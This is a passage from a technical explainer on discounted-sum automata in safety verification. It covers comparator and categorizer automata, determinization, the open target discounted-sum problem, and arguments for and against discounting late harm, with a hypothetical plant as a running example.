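| – | – | 0 | 4 | open |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | (4 − 2) × 2 = 4 | open |
| 1 | 3 | 3.5 | (4 − 3) × 2 = 2 | open |
| 2 | 1 | 3.75 | (2 − 1) × 2 = 2 | open |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | (2 − 2) × 2 = 0 | open |
| 4 | 1 | 4.0625 | (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 | over budget |

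If steps 3 and 4 had added nothing to the discounted sum, the gap value would have risen from 2 to 4 and then to 8. Because 8 is above the live range, the run would have been certain to comply.

The gap in this example is always a whole number, because each step subtracts a whole number from it and doubles the result. Only finitely many whole numbers lie between 0 and 6, so a finite-state machine can track the gap. A run that starts at 4 can reach only the live values 0, 2, 4 and 6. With one more state for each of the two final verdicts, the machine needs six states. The same reasoning works whenever 1/γ is a whole number. If the threshold is a fraction with denominator q, the gap values are multiples of 1/q, and the live range still contains only finitely many of them.

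At γ = 2/3, each update multiplies by 3/2 instead. Starting from a gap of 4, the costs 1, 2, 2 and 1 give gap values of 9/2, 15/4, 21/8 and 39/16. The denominator doubles at every step, so no value repeats, and a machine that stores gap values exactly can need infinitely many states. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100/99, and the denominators can grow as powers of 99.

### Comparators and categorizers

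Bansal, Chaudhuri and Vardi (2018), in *Comparator automata in quantitative verification*, turned this idea into a general tool, the *comparator automaton*, which reads two sequences of weights in parallel and determines which has the larger discounted sum. A single gap value is enough, because the difference between two discounted sums is the discounted sum of the step-by-step differences. They proved that a finite-state comparator for discounted sums exists exactly when 1/γ is a whole number.

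To check inclusion, an algorithm pairs each run of the system with every run of the specification on the same events, and a comparator picks out the pairs in which the specification's sum is at least as large. Inclusion holds if every run of the system appears in at least one such pair, and checking this is a standard problem about automata without weights. This algorithm runs in PSPACE, whereas the previous method took exponential time. It can also produce a finite description of all violations, which gives engineers more information than a "no" answer.

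A specification may need more than one threshold, for instance to separate minor, serious and catastrophic damage. One comparator per threshold would work, but the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of thresholds. Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026), in *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs*, avoid this with a single machine that identifies which of n bands contains the discounted sum. For whole-number costs up to μ and thresholds with denominators up to q, the number of states is at most proportional to

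nμq(1 + log(μq)),

where the logarithm has base 1/γ.

The saving is possible because the difference between two thresholds' gap values grows by a factor of 1/γ at every step, so at most one of them can stay live for long. With ten bands, whole-number thresholds, costs up to 1,000 and γ = 1/2, at most one threshold is live after 12 steps. The paper's bounds give about 520,000 states, compared with about 2.6 × 10³² for tracking nine thresholds separately.

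An algorithm can combine a categorizer with an MDP to compute a policy that minimises the probability of exceeding a discounted budget. The ordinary Bellman equations cannot do this because the best action may depend on how much of the budget the run has already used, which the categorizer's state tracks. Bertrand and colleagues compute the exact optimum in *pseudo-polynomial* time, which is polynomial in the value of the largest cost rather than in its number of digits. They also show that the general problem, which assigns a utility to each band, is PSPACE-hard even for γ = 1/2 and three bands.

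### When is a verdict final?

A run's gap value leaves the live range after finitely many steps and never returns, unless the run's discounted sum exactly equals the threshold, in which case the value stays live for ever. In the example above, the discounted sum is exactly 4 after step 3. The run complies if no further costs follow, but no finite observation can confirm this because another cost could still come. This holds for every γ between 0 and 1. Integral discounting is needed only to keep the number of live values finite.

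Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, give the general definitions. They consider any rule that assigns a value to each infinite sequence of events:

- The rule is *safe* if, whenever the claim "the value is at least v" is false, some finite beginning of the sequence already rules it out.
- The rule is *co-safe* if the same holds for the claim "the value is at most v".

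A discounted sum is both. *Quantitative Language Automata* (2025) uses the fact that co-safety also holds for nondeterministic discounted-sum automata.

Because of co-safety, every violation of a budget of "at most 10" shows up in finite time. A violation of "less than 10" may not, since a run with a sum of exactly 10 violates the limit, but no finite part of the run proves it. Engineers who want to catch every violation during operation should therefore write "at most" rather than "less than".

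Boker and colleagues also call a rule *discounting* if, for any tolerance ε, there is a number of steps n after which all possible continuations of a sequence have values within ε of one another. They prove that a rule with numerical values is discounting exactly when it is both safe and co-safe. So if false claims of both kinds can be refuted in finite time, the specification must give very little weight to the distant future.

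By contrast, the rule "never harm" is safe but not co-safe if it gives a harmless run the value 1 and any other run the value 0. A single harmful step refutes the claim that the value is 1, but no finite observation of a harmless run can refute the claim that harm will eventually occur.

Finite evidence also speeds up the algorithms. In Bansal's thesis, comparators for discounted sums are automata that only need to detect a finite witness, which avoids a computationally intensive construction for infinite sequences. The thesis presents two tools that check inclusion for integer discount factors, QuIP and its successor QuIPFly.

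### The price of a whole number

Integral discounting restricts γ to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which excludes the common choice of γ = 0.99. The largest allowed value, 1/2, has an effective horizon of only two steps. At that value, a harm at step 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and the leak worth 1,000 stays within a budget of 10 if it comes at step 7 or later.

Scaling up the costs to offset the discounting does not help much. The hardness proof for categorizers multiplies the cost at step i by 2ⁱ, which exactly cancels the discounting at γ = 1/2. A designer could do the same to give late harms their full weight. But the number of states in a categorizer grows with the largest cost, and the leak at step 1,000 would need a penalty of about 10³⁰⁴.

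Another approach treats a block of many steps as one step. Over k steps, a factor of 0.99 becomes 0.99ᵏ, so a suitable block would need (100/99)ᵏ to be a whole number. No k satisfies this, because 99 and 100 have no common factor. The closest simple match is a block of 69 steps, over which the weight falls to 0.4998, just under 1/2.

A designer can use this approximation by giving every step in a block the same weight. Steps 0 to 68 then have a weight of 1, steps 69 to 137 a weight of 1/2, and so on. These weights are never smaller than those for γ = 0.99, so any run that meets the block budget also meets the original budget. Some runs meet the original budget but not the block budget, because some of the new weights are nearly twice as large. Delaying a harm by a single step across a block boundary also halves its weight.

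The comparator must now track the position within the block as well as the gap value. It subtracts costs during the block and doubles the gap value at the end. For blocks of k steps and whole-number costs up to C, it needs at most about 1.5k²C live states. With k = 69 and C = 1,000, the bound is about 7.2 million states, and the verifier must still combine these with the states of the plant.

This gives a finite-state comparator for weights close to those of γ = 0.99, but the leak at step 1,000 still adds only 0.061 to the sum. With blocks of 10,000 steps, the leak would count in full and storage would fail. But the bound on the number of live states would rise to about 150 billion, and a leak at step 70,000 would still fit the budget.

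### Making an automaton deterministic

Deterministic automata are easy to check, so a natural approach is to convert a nondeterministic automaton into an equivalent deterministic one. Boker and Henzinger do this by tracking every state the automaton could be in. For each state, they take the lowest discounted sum of any run ending there, subtract the lowest sum of any run so far, and record the difference divided by γ once for every step taken. If this gap grows too large, no continuation can make up for it, and the algorithm discards that run.

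For integral discounting, the lags have finitely many possible values, so the procedure always ends. The new automaton has up to mⁿ states, where n is the number of original states and m is the largest difference between weights once they are scaled to whole numbers. With ten states and m = 100, that is up to 10²⁰ states. For some automata, the new automaton provably needs exponentially many states.

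This guarantee applies to *complete* automata, in which every state has a transition for every event. *Determinization of Integral Discounted-Sum Automata is Decidable* (Almagor and Dafni, 2023) gives a small example of what can go wrong when an automaton is incomplete. In a version set in the plant, operators can patch a tank for 2 per step or seal it once for 3, but can never empty a sealed tank. The automaton assigns each sequence of events its lowest possible cost.

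At γ = 1/3, patching forever costs 3 in total, so sealing never saves money, and a deterministic automaton can simply always patch. At γ = 1/2, patching forever costs 4, so sealing at once is cheaper, but only if nobody has to empty the tank later. The patching run's lag grows without limit, but the run remains relevant because it may turn out to be the only possible one, so no deterministic automaton is equivalent. Almagor and Dafni prove that an algorithm can determine, for any automaton with integral discounting, whether a deterministic equivalent exists.

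For every rational γ outside the integral class, Boker and Henzinger construct a complete automaton that has no deterministic equivalent. In their example, γ = 2/5 and the automaton gives each sequence of numbers the smaller of 0 and its discounted sum. On the input 2, −4, −2, 0, −2, the run that adds up the numbers has lags of 5, 2.5, 1.25, 3.125 and 2.8125. The input can continue without any lag repeating or becoming unrecoverable, so a deterministic automaton would need infinitely many states. Other automata with the same γ may have deterministic equivalents.

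### Approximate answers near γ = 0.99

Every complete discounted-sum automaton has a deterministic approximation, whatever its discount factor. The most direct way to build one is to list all event sequences up to a length beyond which later events have a negligible effect on the sum. Boker and Henzinger's better method rounds each lag to a multiple of a fixed small number. It rounds at every step, but the total error stays bounded because later rounding errors are discounted too.

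For a two-state automaton with two possible events, γ = 128/129 (about 0.992), weights that differ by up to 1,024 and a tolerance of 0.5, listing sequences requires sequences of 1,516 steps and about 10⁴⁵⁶ states. The bound for rounding is about 10¹⁵ states. Even rounding is impractical here, and Boker and Henzinger prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general.

An approximate inclusion check can prove that a system violates its specification, but it can prove compliance only to within ε. The algorithm approximates both automata to within ε/4, subtracts the specification's value from the system's and finds the largest difference. If that is more than ε/2, the system exceeds its allowance on some sequence. Otherwise, any excess is at most ε. An engineer who needs proof of full compliance can first lower every weight in the specification by ε(1−γ), which reduces each allowance by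 ε. If the largest difference is then at most ε/2, the system meets the original specification.

Without this adjustment, a large harm can fall within the tolerance. At γ = 0.99, an undiscounted harm of about 11,600 at step 1,000 changes the discounted sum by only 0.5.

For γ between 1/2 and 1, Bansal's thesis presents an *anytime* algorithm, which produces increasingly accurate approximate answers until someone stops it. Each round approximates inclusion from below and from above, and if neither approximation settles the question, the next round uses a smaller tolerance. If the system exceeds its allowance on some sequence, the algorithm will detect this once the tolerance is small enough. But if the system uses up its allowance exactly on some sequence, the rounds may continue forever.

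Exact ties also complicate estimates of probability. Suppose a finite Markov chain describes the plant under a fixed policy, and the specification caps the probability that the discounted damage exceeds 10. An algorithm can follow all runs for n steps and separately total the probability of runs that are certain to exceed 10 and of runs that are certain not to. The probability of the undecided runs shrinks as n grows, but only down to the probability that the sum equals exactly 10. If that probability is not zero, the algorithm cannot determine from the undecided share alone when its estimate is accurate enough.

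*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) solves this by computing the probability of an exact tie for any rational γ. On a run that ends exactly on the threshold, the gap value at each step equals the discounted sum of the rest of the run. The paper proves that runs on which these sums take infinitely many different values have total probability zero. A finite automaton can recognise the remaining tied runs, and its size is at most proportional to bq²μ, where b and q are the denominators of the threshold and of γ, and μ is the largest cost. For γ = 99/100, a threshold of 10 and costs up to 1,000, that product is 10 million. Subtracting the probability of a tie from the undecided share shows how accurate the estimate is.

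Software support is limited. QuAK, which its developers call the first general tool for quantitative automata, handles maxima, minima and long-run averages but not discounted sums. *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension that returns a sequence of events violating inclusion, and lists discounted-sum automata as future work. An engineer who wants to use γ = 0.99 can do without such a tool by writing the specification as a deterministic automaton, because a standard linear-programming solver can then do the check.

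## Which questions about discounted-sum automata are still open?

Nobody knows whether an algorithm can always decide universality or inclusion when the specification is a nondeterministic automaton and 1/γ is not a whole number. The open cases include the common choice γ = 0.99. Much of the difficulty comes from a problem about exact sums.

### The target discounted-sum problem

The target discounted-sum problem is to decide, given a rational discount factor γ, two rational weights a and b, and a rational target t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Jean-François Raskin raised it while analysing discounted-sum automata, and Udi Boker, Thomas Henzinger and Jan Otop studied it in *The Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, which first appeared in 2015.

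Suppose every step at the plant costs either 3 or 7, and γ = 2/5. Can the discounted sum be exactly 10? A cost of 3 at every step already adds up to 3/(1 − 2/5) = 5. The other 5 must come from the steps that cost 4 more, so the discounted weights of those steps must add up to 5/4, or 1.25. The question is now whether digits d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, each 0 or 1, exist such that

d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + d₃γ³ + … = 1.25.

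The same two operations, subtracting the smaller weight and dividing by the difference, turn any pair of weights into 0 and 1.

In decimal notation, 3.56 means 3 + 5/10 + 6/100. The sum above has the same form, with 1/γ = 5/2 in place of 10. So the question is whether 1.25 can be written in base 5/2 with only the digits 0 and 1. Some numbers can't be, although every positive number could be if the digit 2 were also allowed.

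### Following one number

To find the digits, an algorithm can track the gap value, which starts at 1.25. After each digit, it subtracts the digit from the gap value and multiplies the result by 5/2. The search fails if the gap value leaves the live range of 0 to 5/3.

The gap value determines each digit. If the gap value is 1 or more, the digit must be 1, because a 0 would raise the gap value to at least 2.5. If the gap value is below 1, the digit must be 0, because a 1 would make the gap value negative.

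| Step | Gap value before the step | Digit | New gap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 25/16 = 1.563 |
| 2 | 1.563 | 1 | 45/32 = 1.406 |
| 3 | 1.406 | 1 | 65/64 = 1.016 |
| 4 | 1.016 | 1 | 5/128 = 0.039 |
| 5 | 0.039 | 0 | 25/256 = 0.098 |
| 6 | 0.098 | 0 | 125/512 = 0.244 |
| 7 | 0.244 | 0 | 625/1,024 = 0.610 |
| 8 | 0.610 | 0 | 3,125/2,048 = 1.526 |
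| 9 | 1.526 | 1 | 5,385/4,096 = 1.315 |
| 10 | 1.315 | 1 | 6,445/8,192 = 0.787 |
| 11 | 0.787 | 0 | 32,225/16,384 = 1.967 |

The last gap value is above 5/3, so the answer is no, but only narrowly. A plant that follows these digits and then has weight 7 at every later step has a discounted sum of about 9.99998.

The search ends differently for a target of 25/21, about 1.19, because the gap value returns to 25/21 after the digits 1 and 0. These two digits can therefore repeat forever, so the answer is yes.

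The problem is hard because there is a third possibility, that the gap value stays in range forever without repeating. The target would then have a representation, but the search would never end. In the table, the denominator doubles at every step, so no gap value could repeat, and the search could end only if the answer was no.

Nobody knows whether any rational target in base 5/2 behaves in this third way. If none does, the problem is decidable for γ = 2/5, because an algorithm can test for representations that eventually repeat. Boker, Henzinger and Otop ruled out some candidates. If a sequence of 0s and 1s has a rational sum at γ = 2/5, then after a 1 at step n, the next 1, if there is one, comes within at most about 0.76n steps plus a constant. A sequence with 1s only at steps 3, 9, 27, 81 and so on has longer gaps, so its sum is irrational. But many sequences that never eventually repeat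 have shorter gaps, and this bound doesn't rule them out.

Fractional bases are poorly understood even when representations are known to exist. The mathematician Nikita Sidorov told the three researchers that "virtually nothing is known" about the expansion of 2/5 in base 3/2.

The target problem has equivalents elsewhere in mathematics. For γ = 2/5, it is the same as asking whether a given fraction remains if we keep removing middle fifths, first from the interval from 0 to 1, then from both remaining pieces, and so on forever. The search in the table corresponds to the fraction 3/4, which is removed in the twelfth round.

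An algorithm for a well-known problem about repeated functions would also solve the puzzle. *Reachability problems for PAMs* (Kurganskyy and Potapov, 2015) considers functions whose graph consists of finitely many straight pieces. The problem is to decide whether applying such a function repeatedly takes one given fraction to another, and it is open even for functions with two pieces. The paper gives an algorithm for a class that includes functions with the same slope on every piece, such as the gap update, whose slope is 5/2 throughout. However, this algorithm determines whether the values ever reach a single point, while the target problem is whether they ever enter a range, here everything above 5/3.

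### Why universality is at least as hard

Boker, Henzinger and Otop turn the puzzle into a question about a small automaton. For the target 1.25, the automaton reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and has two runs on each sequence. The first run gives each digit d the weight d − 0.75, and the second gives it 0.75 − d. A constant 0.75 has a discounted sum of 1.25 at γ = 2/5, so for digits with discounted sum S, the two runs have the values S − 1.25 and 1.25 − S.

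The automaton takes the larger of the two, which is the distance between S and 1.25. That distance is above 0 for every sequence exactly when no sequence hits the target. An algorithm for either strict universality ("above v" instead of "at least v") or strict inclusion would therefore solve the target problem. If the target problem turns out to be undecidable, strict universality and strict inclusion are undecidable too.

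The implication is known in only one direction. An algorithm for the target problem would not necessarily settle universality, because a nondeterministic automaton can have many runs on the same sequence, and universality depends on all of them.

### The solved cases

If 1/γ is a whole number, only finitely many gap values are possible, so the search must end or repeat, and the problem is in PSPACE.

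The problem is also in PSPACE, for any rational γ, if the sequence must eventually repeat. Such a sequence has finitely many gap values, so their denominators are bounded. An algorithm can list all the possible gap values and look for a loop among them. For γ = 0.99, a target of 10 and whole-number costs up to 1,000, the possible values are the multiples of 1/99 from 0 to 100,000, about 9.9 million in total.

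This case also covers finite sequences, because a finite sequence followed by endless zeros eventually repeats. The result extends to any finite set of weights and to sequences that must follow a pattern a finite-state machine can check. Boker, Henzinger and Otop used it for their PSPACE result on functional automata over finite sequences of events. A 2025 revision corrected the statements of three theorems in this group.

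The last solved case looks as if it should cover γ = 0.99. If γ is at least 1/2 and the system can choose freely between 0 and 1 at every step, it can hit every target from 0 to 1/(1−γ). The rule is the same as in the table: choose 1 if the gap value is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A gap value below 1 then grows to less than 1/γ, which is no more than 1/(1−γ) when γ is at least 1/2. A gap value of 1 or more also stays within the range, since

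(1/(1−γ) − 1)/γ = 1/(1−γ).

The gap value never leaves the range, so the sum must equal the target.

But real systems can rarely choose at every step. Suppose the plant can discharge waste only at steps 0, 69, 138 and so on, and each discharge adds 1 before discounting. At γ = 0.99, the weight is multiplied by 0.99⁶⁹, or about 0.49984, from one opportunity to the next, so the effective discount factor for the target problem is just below 1/2. If the plant skips step 0 and discharges at every later opportunity, the discounted sum is about 0.99935. If it discharges at step 0, the sum is at least 1. No run has a sum strictly between these two numbers.

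Each later choice leaves similar holes, which take up about 0.03 per cent of what remains. A target picked at random would typically fall into one only after about 3,000 choices, or more than 200,000 steps. If a choice came every 68 steps instead, the effective factor would be 0.505 and there would be no holes.

An automaton can express this kind of restriction by cycling through 69 states and giving every event weight 0 in all but one of them. Universality at γ = 0.99 is therefore at least as hard as the target problem at γ = 0.99⁶⁹, which no known algorithm solves in general.

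### Several discount factors

All these problems use a single discount factor γ for every transition. An automaton can also have a different discount factor on each transition, for example to model an interest rate that changes monthly. The weight of a step is then the product of the factors on all earlier transitions.

Boker and Hefetz (2023), in *On the Comparison of Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors*, proved that inclusion becomes undecidable for such automata, even if every factor is 1 divided by a whole number. Their proof makes the automata count. Counting is normally difficult under discounting, because an early increase outweighs a later decrease. Boker and Hefetz avoid this by giving a transition with factor γ the weight 1 − γ. Two transitions with factors 1/5 and 1/4 then have the sum

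4/5 + (1/5)(3/4) = 0.95,

and in the opposite order the sum is 3/4 + (1/4)(4/5), which is also 0.95. In general, the sum is 1 minus the product of all the factors, so the order has no effect.

One automaton can use the factor 1/5 whenever a counter goes up and 1/4 whenever it goes down, while another swaps the two. After three increases and three decreases, both products are 1/8,000. After three increases and two decreases, they are 1/2,000 and 1/1,600. The products are equal only if the counter is back at 0. This test lets a comparison of two automata check the steps of a two-counter machine, so inclusion is undecidable for the same reason as model checking with an averaging operator.

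The proof relies on runs that read the same events but use different factors. *Discounted-Sum Automata with Multiple Discount Factors* (Boker and Hefetz, 2025) calls an automaton *tidy* if the events so far determine the factor. The factor may depend, for instance, on the latest event or the time elapsed. Two tidy automata that follow the same rule are as easy to compare as automata with a single integral factor. These results cover only factors of 1/2 or less, so they do not help with slow harm.

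Two automata may also have different discount factors, one each. Suppose the damage from a plant has a factor of 0.999, while the allowance in its permit, which is deterministic, has a factor of 0.99. The allowance then loses weight much faster than the damage. Suppose also that, measured from the current step, the allowance for the rest of a run can vary by at most 100, and any departure from the most damaging course reduces the damage by at least 1. From step 509 on, no reduction in the allowance can offset such a departure. The algorithm of Boker and Hefetz therefore examines all combinations only up to that step. After that, it considers only the most damaging courses and picks the one with the smallest allowance.

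The table shows what is known about inclusion for these classes.

| Automata | Status of inclusion |
|---|---|
| One integral factor for both | decidable, in PSPACE |
| A different integral factor for each | decidable |
| Several integral factors in one automaton, unrestricted | undecidable; the strict form is open for infinite sequences |
| Several integral factors, tidy, same rule for both | decidable, in PSPACE |
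| Functional automata, one rational factor, finite sequences | decidable, in PSPACE |
| Deterministic specification, any rational factor for each | decidable |
| Nondeterministic specification, one non-integral factor for both | open |

*Discounted-Sum Automata with Real-Valued Discount Factors* (Boker, 2024) extends the subject beyond rational discount factors. Irrational ones are of mathematical interest because, by a theorem of Klaus Schmidt, whole numbers are the only rational bases in which the greedy expansion of every fraction could eventually repeat. Any other base with this property must therefore be irrational.

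The target problem was still open in autumn 2026. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (May 2026) describes it as open and shows that a problem about games with several players is at least as hard.

### When chance picks the costs

In September 2026, Bertrand and colleagues published a method for computing the probability of an exact tie. It solves a version of the puzzle in which a finite Markov chain generates the costs, and it runs in pseudo-polynomial time.

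The probability is easier to find than a yes-or-no answer because the runs that cause difficulty, those with infinitely many gap values, have total probability zero.

The proof starts with chains in which every state can reach every other. Some state and target make an exact hit most likely, with probability p. After one step, the chain is in a new state with a new gap value, and the chance of an exact hit from there is at most p. These chances average to p over all possible steps, so each must equal p. The same holds after any number of steps.

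Suppose p is above zero, but some run from the starting state has a sum other than the target. After every step of that run, an exact hit on the target is still possible, so the sum needed for a hit and the sum of the rest of the run both lie in the range of possible sums. But the difference between them grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step and eventually exceeds the width of that range, which is a contradiction. So in such a chain, either an exact hit has probability zero or every run hits the target.

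In the second case, each state has one fixed value for the rest of the run, so there are only as many gap values as states. Any finite Markov chain ends up, with probability 1, in a part where all states can reach one another, so the result extends to every finite chain.

If the plant's costs keep varying at random forever, its discounted damage equals the budget with probability zero. Such a tie can have positive probability only if the plant may enter a condition in which the rest of the sum is certain, such as a shutdown with no further costs. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance of damage worth 10 at step 0 followed by such a shutdown, the sum is exactly 10 with probability at least 1 per cent. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether a chain's discounted sum takes any single value with positive probability.

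For chains, Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether the probability of exceeding a threshold is always a rational number and whether an algorithm can compute it exactly instead of approximating it.

### Policies that need infinite memory

The problem is only partly solved for MDPs, where a policy chooses the actions. Bertrand and colleagues can compute the lowest probability of an exact hit over all policies, and the highest over policies with finite memory. How to compute the highest probability over all policies is still open, because doing so would solve the original puzzle, since an MDP with one state and two actions can produce any sequence made up of two weights.

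Limiting a policy to finite memory can change whether it can hit the target. In one example, an MDP has one state and two actions, which cost 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is 2/3 and the target is 3/2. Because γ is above 1/2, the rule from the solved case works, and a policy that takes the cost-1 action whenever the gap value is at least 1 hits the target with certainty. Its first nine costs are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

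But the gap values never repeat. The first is 3/2, and whichever actions the policy takes, the next is an odd number divided by 4, then an odd number divided by 8, and so on. A policy needs ever more memory to store these fractions. A finite-memory policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, which can hit the target with positive probability only if the gap values stay within a finite set. Every finite-memory policy therefore hits the target with probability zero, even if it chooses actions at random.

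The target problem affects more practical questions, including *percentile queries*, even though no plant operator wants damage to equal an exact number. A percentile query might ask whether some policy keeps the discounted damage at or below 10 with a probability of at least 99 per cent, and it may combine several conditions of this kind. Requiring a sum of at most 10 and a sum of at least 10, both with probability 1, means requiring a sum of exactly 10, so percentile queries in general are at least as hard as the target problem. Choosing a policy when each band of discounted sums has its own utility is also at least as hard, though the categorizers of Bertrand and colleagues make this possible for integral discounting.

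This reduction needs both upper and lower limits, but a safety specification usually has only an upper limit. The reduction therefore does not show that checking a single cap on the probability of excessive damage is equally hard.

### Does an exact tie matter?

Boker, Henzinger and Otop also show that exact ties are the main obstacle to deciding universality. If no sequence of the automaton's weights has a discounted sum equal to the threshold, universality is decidable for any rational γ. Without ties, every verdict becomes final after finitely many steps, and because each step has finitely many possible weights, a single bound on the number of steps holds for all sequences. An algorithm can then check every sequence of events up to that length.

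As stated, the theorem does not help at γ = 0.99, because freely chosen weights can produce a discounted sum equal to any threshold in range. But the same argument works when restricted to runs the automaton can produce. If none of these runs has a discounted sum exactly equal to the threshold, the search terminates.

The number of steps depends on how close the nearest run comes to the threshold. If step costs range from 0 to 1,000, γ = 0.99, and the nearest run misses the threshold by one millionth, all verdicts are final after about 2,520 steps. Even with two possible events per step, there are about 10⁷⁵⁹ sequences of that length, so the algorithm is only of theoretical interest.

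Changing the budget slightly does not always avoid ties, where a run's sum exactly equals the budget. If the system has enough freedom, its possible sums fill a whole interval, so each budget in that interval ties with some run. With less freedom, ties can be rare. For example, with γ = 0.99, whole-number costs and a budget of 10, a run whose last nonzero cost comes after step 0 can tie only if that cost is a multiple of 100.

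The tie matters little for safety. A plant whose discounted damage is exactly 10 and one whose damage is a billionth higher are equally dangerous in practice. The lack of an exact algorithm inconveniences anyone who needs to prove full compliance with a nondeterministic specification, but leaving a small margin below the budget removes most of the difficulty.

Solving the target problem would not fix the low weight of late harm. A perfect algorithm would still certify the plant that stores its waste. At γ = 1/2, where universality and inclusion are already decidable, the leak at step 1,000 adds only about 10⁻²⁹⁸ to the discounted sum.

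## Why discount at all, and do the reasons hold for harm?

People discount for largely unrelated reasons: to keep sums finite, to cope with imprecise models, to allow for machines that wear out, and to account for interest. A discounted safety specification assumes that damage should count for less when it comes later. A reason for discounting can be sound for its own purpose without explaining why that should be so.

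### Finite sums and converging algorithms

Without discounting, a plant that does 1 unit of damage at every step and a plant that does 100 both have an infinite total, so the total cannot rank them. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 10,000.

Discounting also guarantees that the standard algorithm settles on an answer. The *Bellman update* puts an estimate V of each state's value into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations to get a new estimate. Suppose two estimates V and W differ by at most d in every state. Their averages over the next states then differ by at most d too, and the equations multiply these averages by γ, so

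largest difference between updated V and updated W ≤ γd.

Mathematicians call such an update a *contraction*. Because each update shrinks the gap between any two sets of values, only one set can satisfy the Bellman equations, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. With γ = 0.99, the error falls by a factor of 1,000 after 688 updates. De Alfaro notes that discounted temporal properties have unique values for the same reason.

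At γ = 1 this argument fails. If a system can move back and forth between two harmless states, the equation for its chance of reaching some target reduces to little more than V = V, which any number satisfies. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on such a chance and the bounds stay at 0.5 and 1 however long it runs. The known remedy is to merge the two states into one and keep only the actions that lead out. So these probabilities can be computed without discounting, but only with a more careful algorithm.

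A deeper obstacle comes from economics, where Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score for infinite sequences can meet two modest demands at once. The first is that swapping the harm at two steps leaves the score unchanged. The second is that the score worsens whenever the harm at one step rises and the harm at the others stays the same. The discounted sum violates the first demand. The probability that any harm occurs violates the second, because a second leak doesn't change it. Rybicki (2012), in *Discounting and Ideas of Intergenerational Equity and Sustainability*, points out that some aggregation methods give all generations equal weight while others favour some of them. Any score for endless runs must fail at least one of the two demands, but the theorem doesn't imply that late steps should count for less. For a fixed period, a plain sum meets both demands.

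### When a tiny risk changes the answer

De Alfaro and colleagues defended discounting in verification partly on the grounds of robustness. Suppose each step, starting with step 0, brings a leak with probability p. The probability that the plant never leaks is 1 if p is zero and 0 if p is anything else. The expected value of discounted "always no leak" is

1 − p/(1 − γ(1−p)),

which changes smoothly.

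| Leak probability per step | Probability of never leaking | Discounted value at γ = 0.99 | Probability of no leak in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one in a million | 0 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |
| one in 10,000 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| one in 100 | 0 | 0.497 | 0.00004 |

No engineer can measure p precisely enough to tell the top two rows apart, so a verdict on "never" may depend on a difference too small to measure. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that the values of formulas in their discounted branching-time logic are not this sensitive. For any tolerance, there is a margin such that changing the model's probabilities by less than the margin changes a formula's value by no more than the tolerance. Under one of their two readings of the formulas, a single margin works for all formulas.

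But the jump from 1 to 0 in the second column is correct. A plant that runs forever with a one-in-a-million risk per step will leak, and the discounted value is 0.9999 only because discounting gives almost no weight to the time when the leak will probably happen. The last column is also robust, and it uses no discounting. If p changes by x, the probability of a leak within 1,000 steps changes by at most 1,000x, and a leak at step 999 counts as much as one at step 0. A deadline ignores everything after it, so it has to be late enough.

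De Alfaro reports a theorem that the discounted value approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. How close γ must be to 1 for the two values to be close depends on the risk p, which is unknown. If p is one in a million, the discounted value is still 0.5 at γ = 0.999999. When a formula has several discount factors, the order in which they approach 1 also matters. In one of de Alfaro's examples, one order gives the probability that the system eventually stays in a set of states forever, and the other gives the probability that it keeps returning to that set.

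### What a learner can promise

Robustness matters even more when nobody has a model and a program must learn from trials. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which temporal goals a program can learn with a guarantee. They required the program to find a policy as close to the best as desired, with any chosen level of confidence short of certainty. The number of trials could depend on the closeness and confidence required and on the size of the problem, but not on the unknown probabilities.

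They prove that this is possible only for *finitary* goals, where a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run complies. "No leak for 100 steps" is finitary, but "never a leak" is not.

The proof starts from two worlds that look alike. In both, the system sits in a starting state and has two actions. Each action leaves the system where it is with probability 1−p. Otherwise one action leads to a harmless dead end and the other to a harmful one, and the worlds differ only in which action does which. Until a learner sees a move out of the starting state, it can only guess. To be right with probability 1−a in both worlds, it needs at least

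ln(2a)/ln(1−p)

trials. For 95 per cent confidence, that is about 2,300 trials if p is one in a thousand and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since the learner doesn't know p, no number of trials is certain to be enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every goal that is not finitary, by labelling the states of such worlds so that meeting the goal amounts to reaching the right dead end. They also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of trials needed for 90 per cent success rose steeply as p fell.

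Alur and colleagues showed that the theorem does not apply to discounted goals, but the guarantee for those goals is about the discounted score, not about leaks. According to Palasamudram and colleagues, earlier work rules out any general method for translating the goal of reaching a target into discounted rewards that preserves even nearly optimal policies.

The theorem does establish that data alone cannot support a promise of "never", though data can support "no leak for N steps". Alur and colleagues mention a fixed horizon as the alternative to discounting but object that it makes the logic less expressive, because "p keeps recurring" and "p holds from some point on" both come to mean that p holds at the last step. This loss matters for some goals, but a ban on leaks loses only the steps after the deadline. The other alternative is to know something about the system beforehand. *A PAC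 Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists earlier methods that assume knowledge of which transitions are possible, or of the smallest probability of any possible transition.

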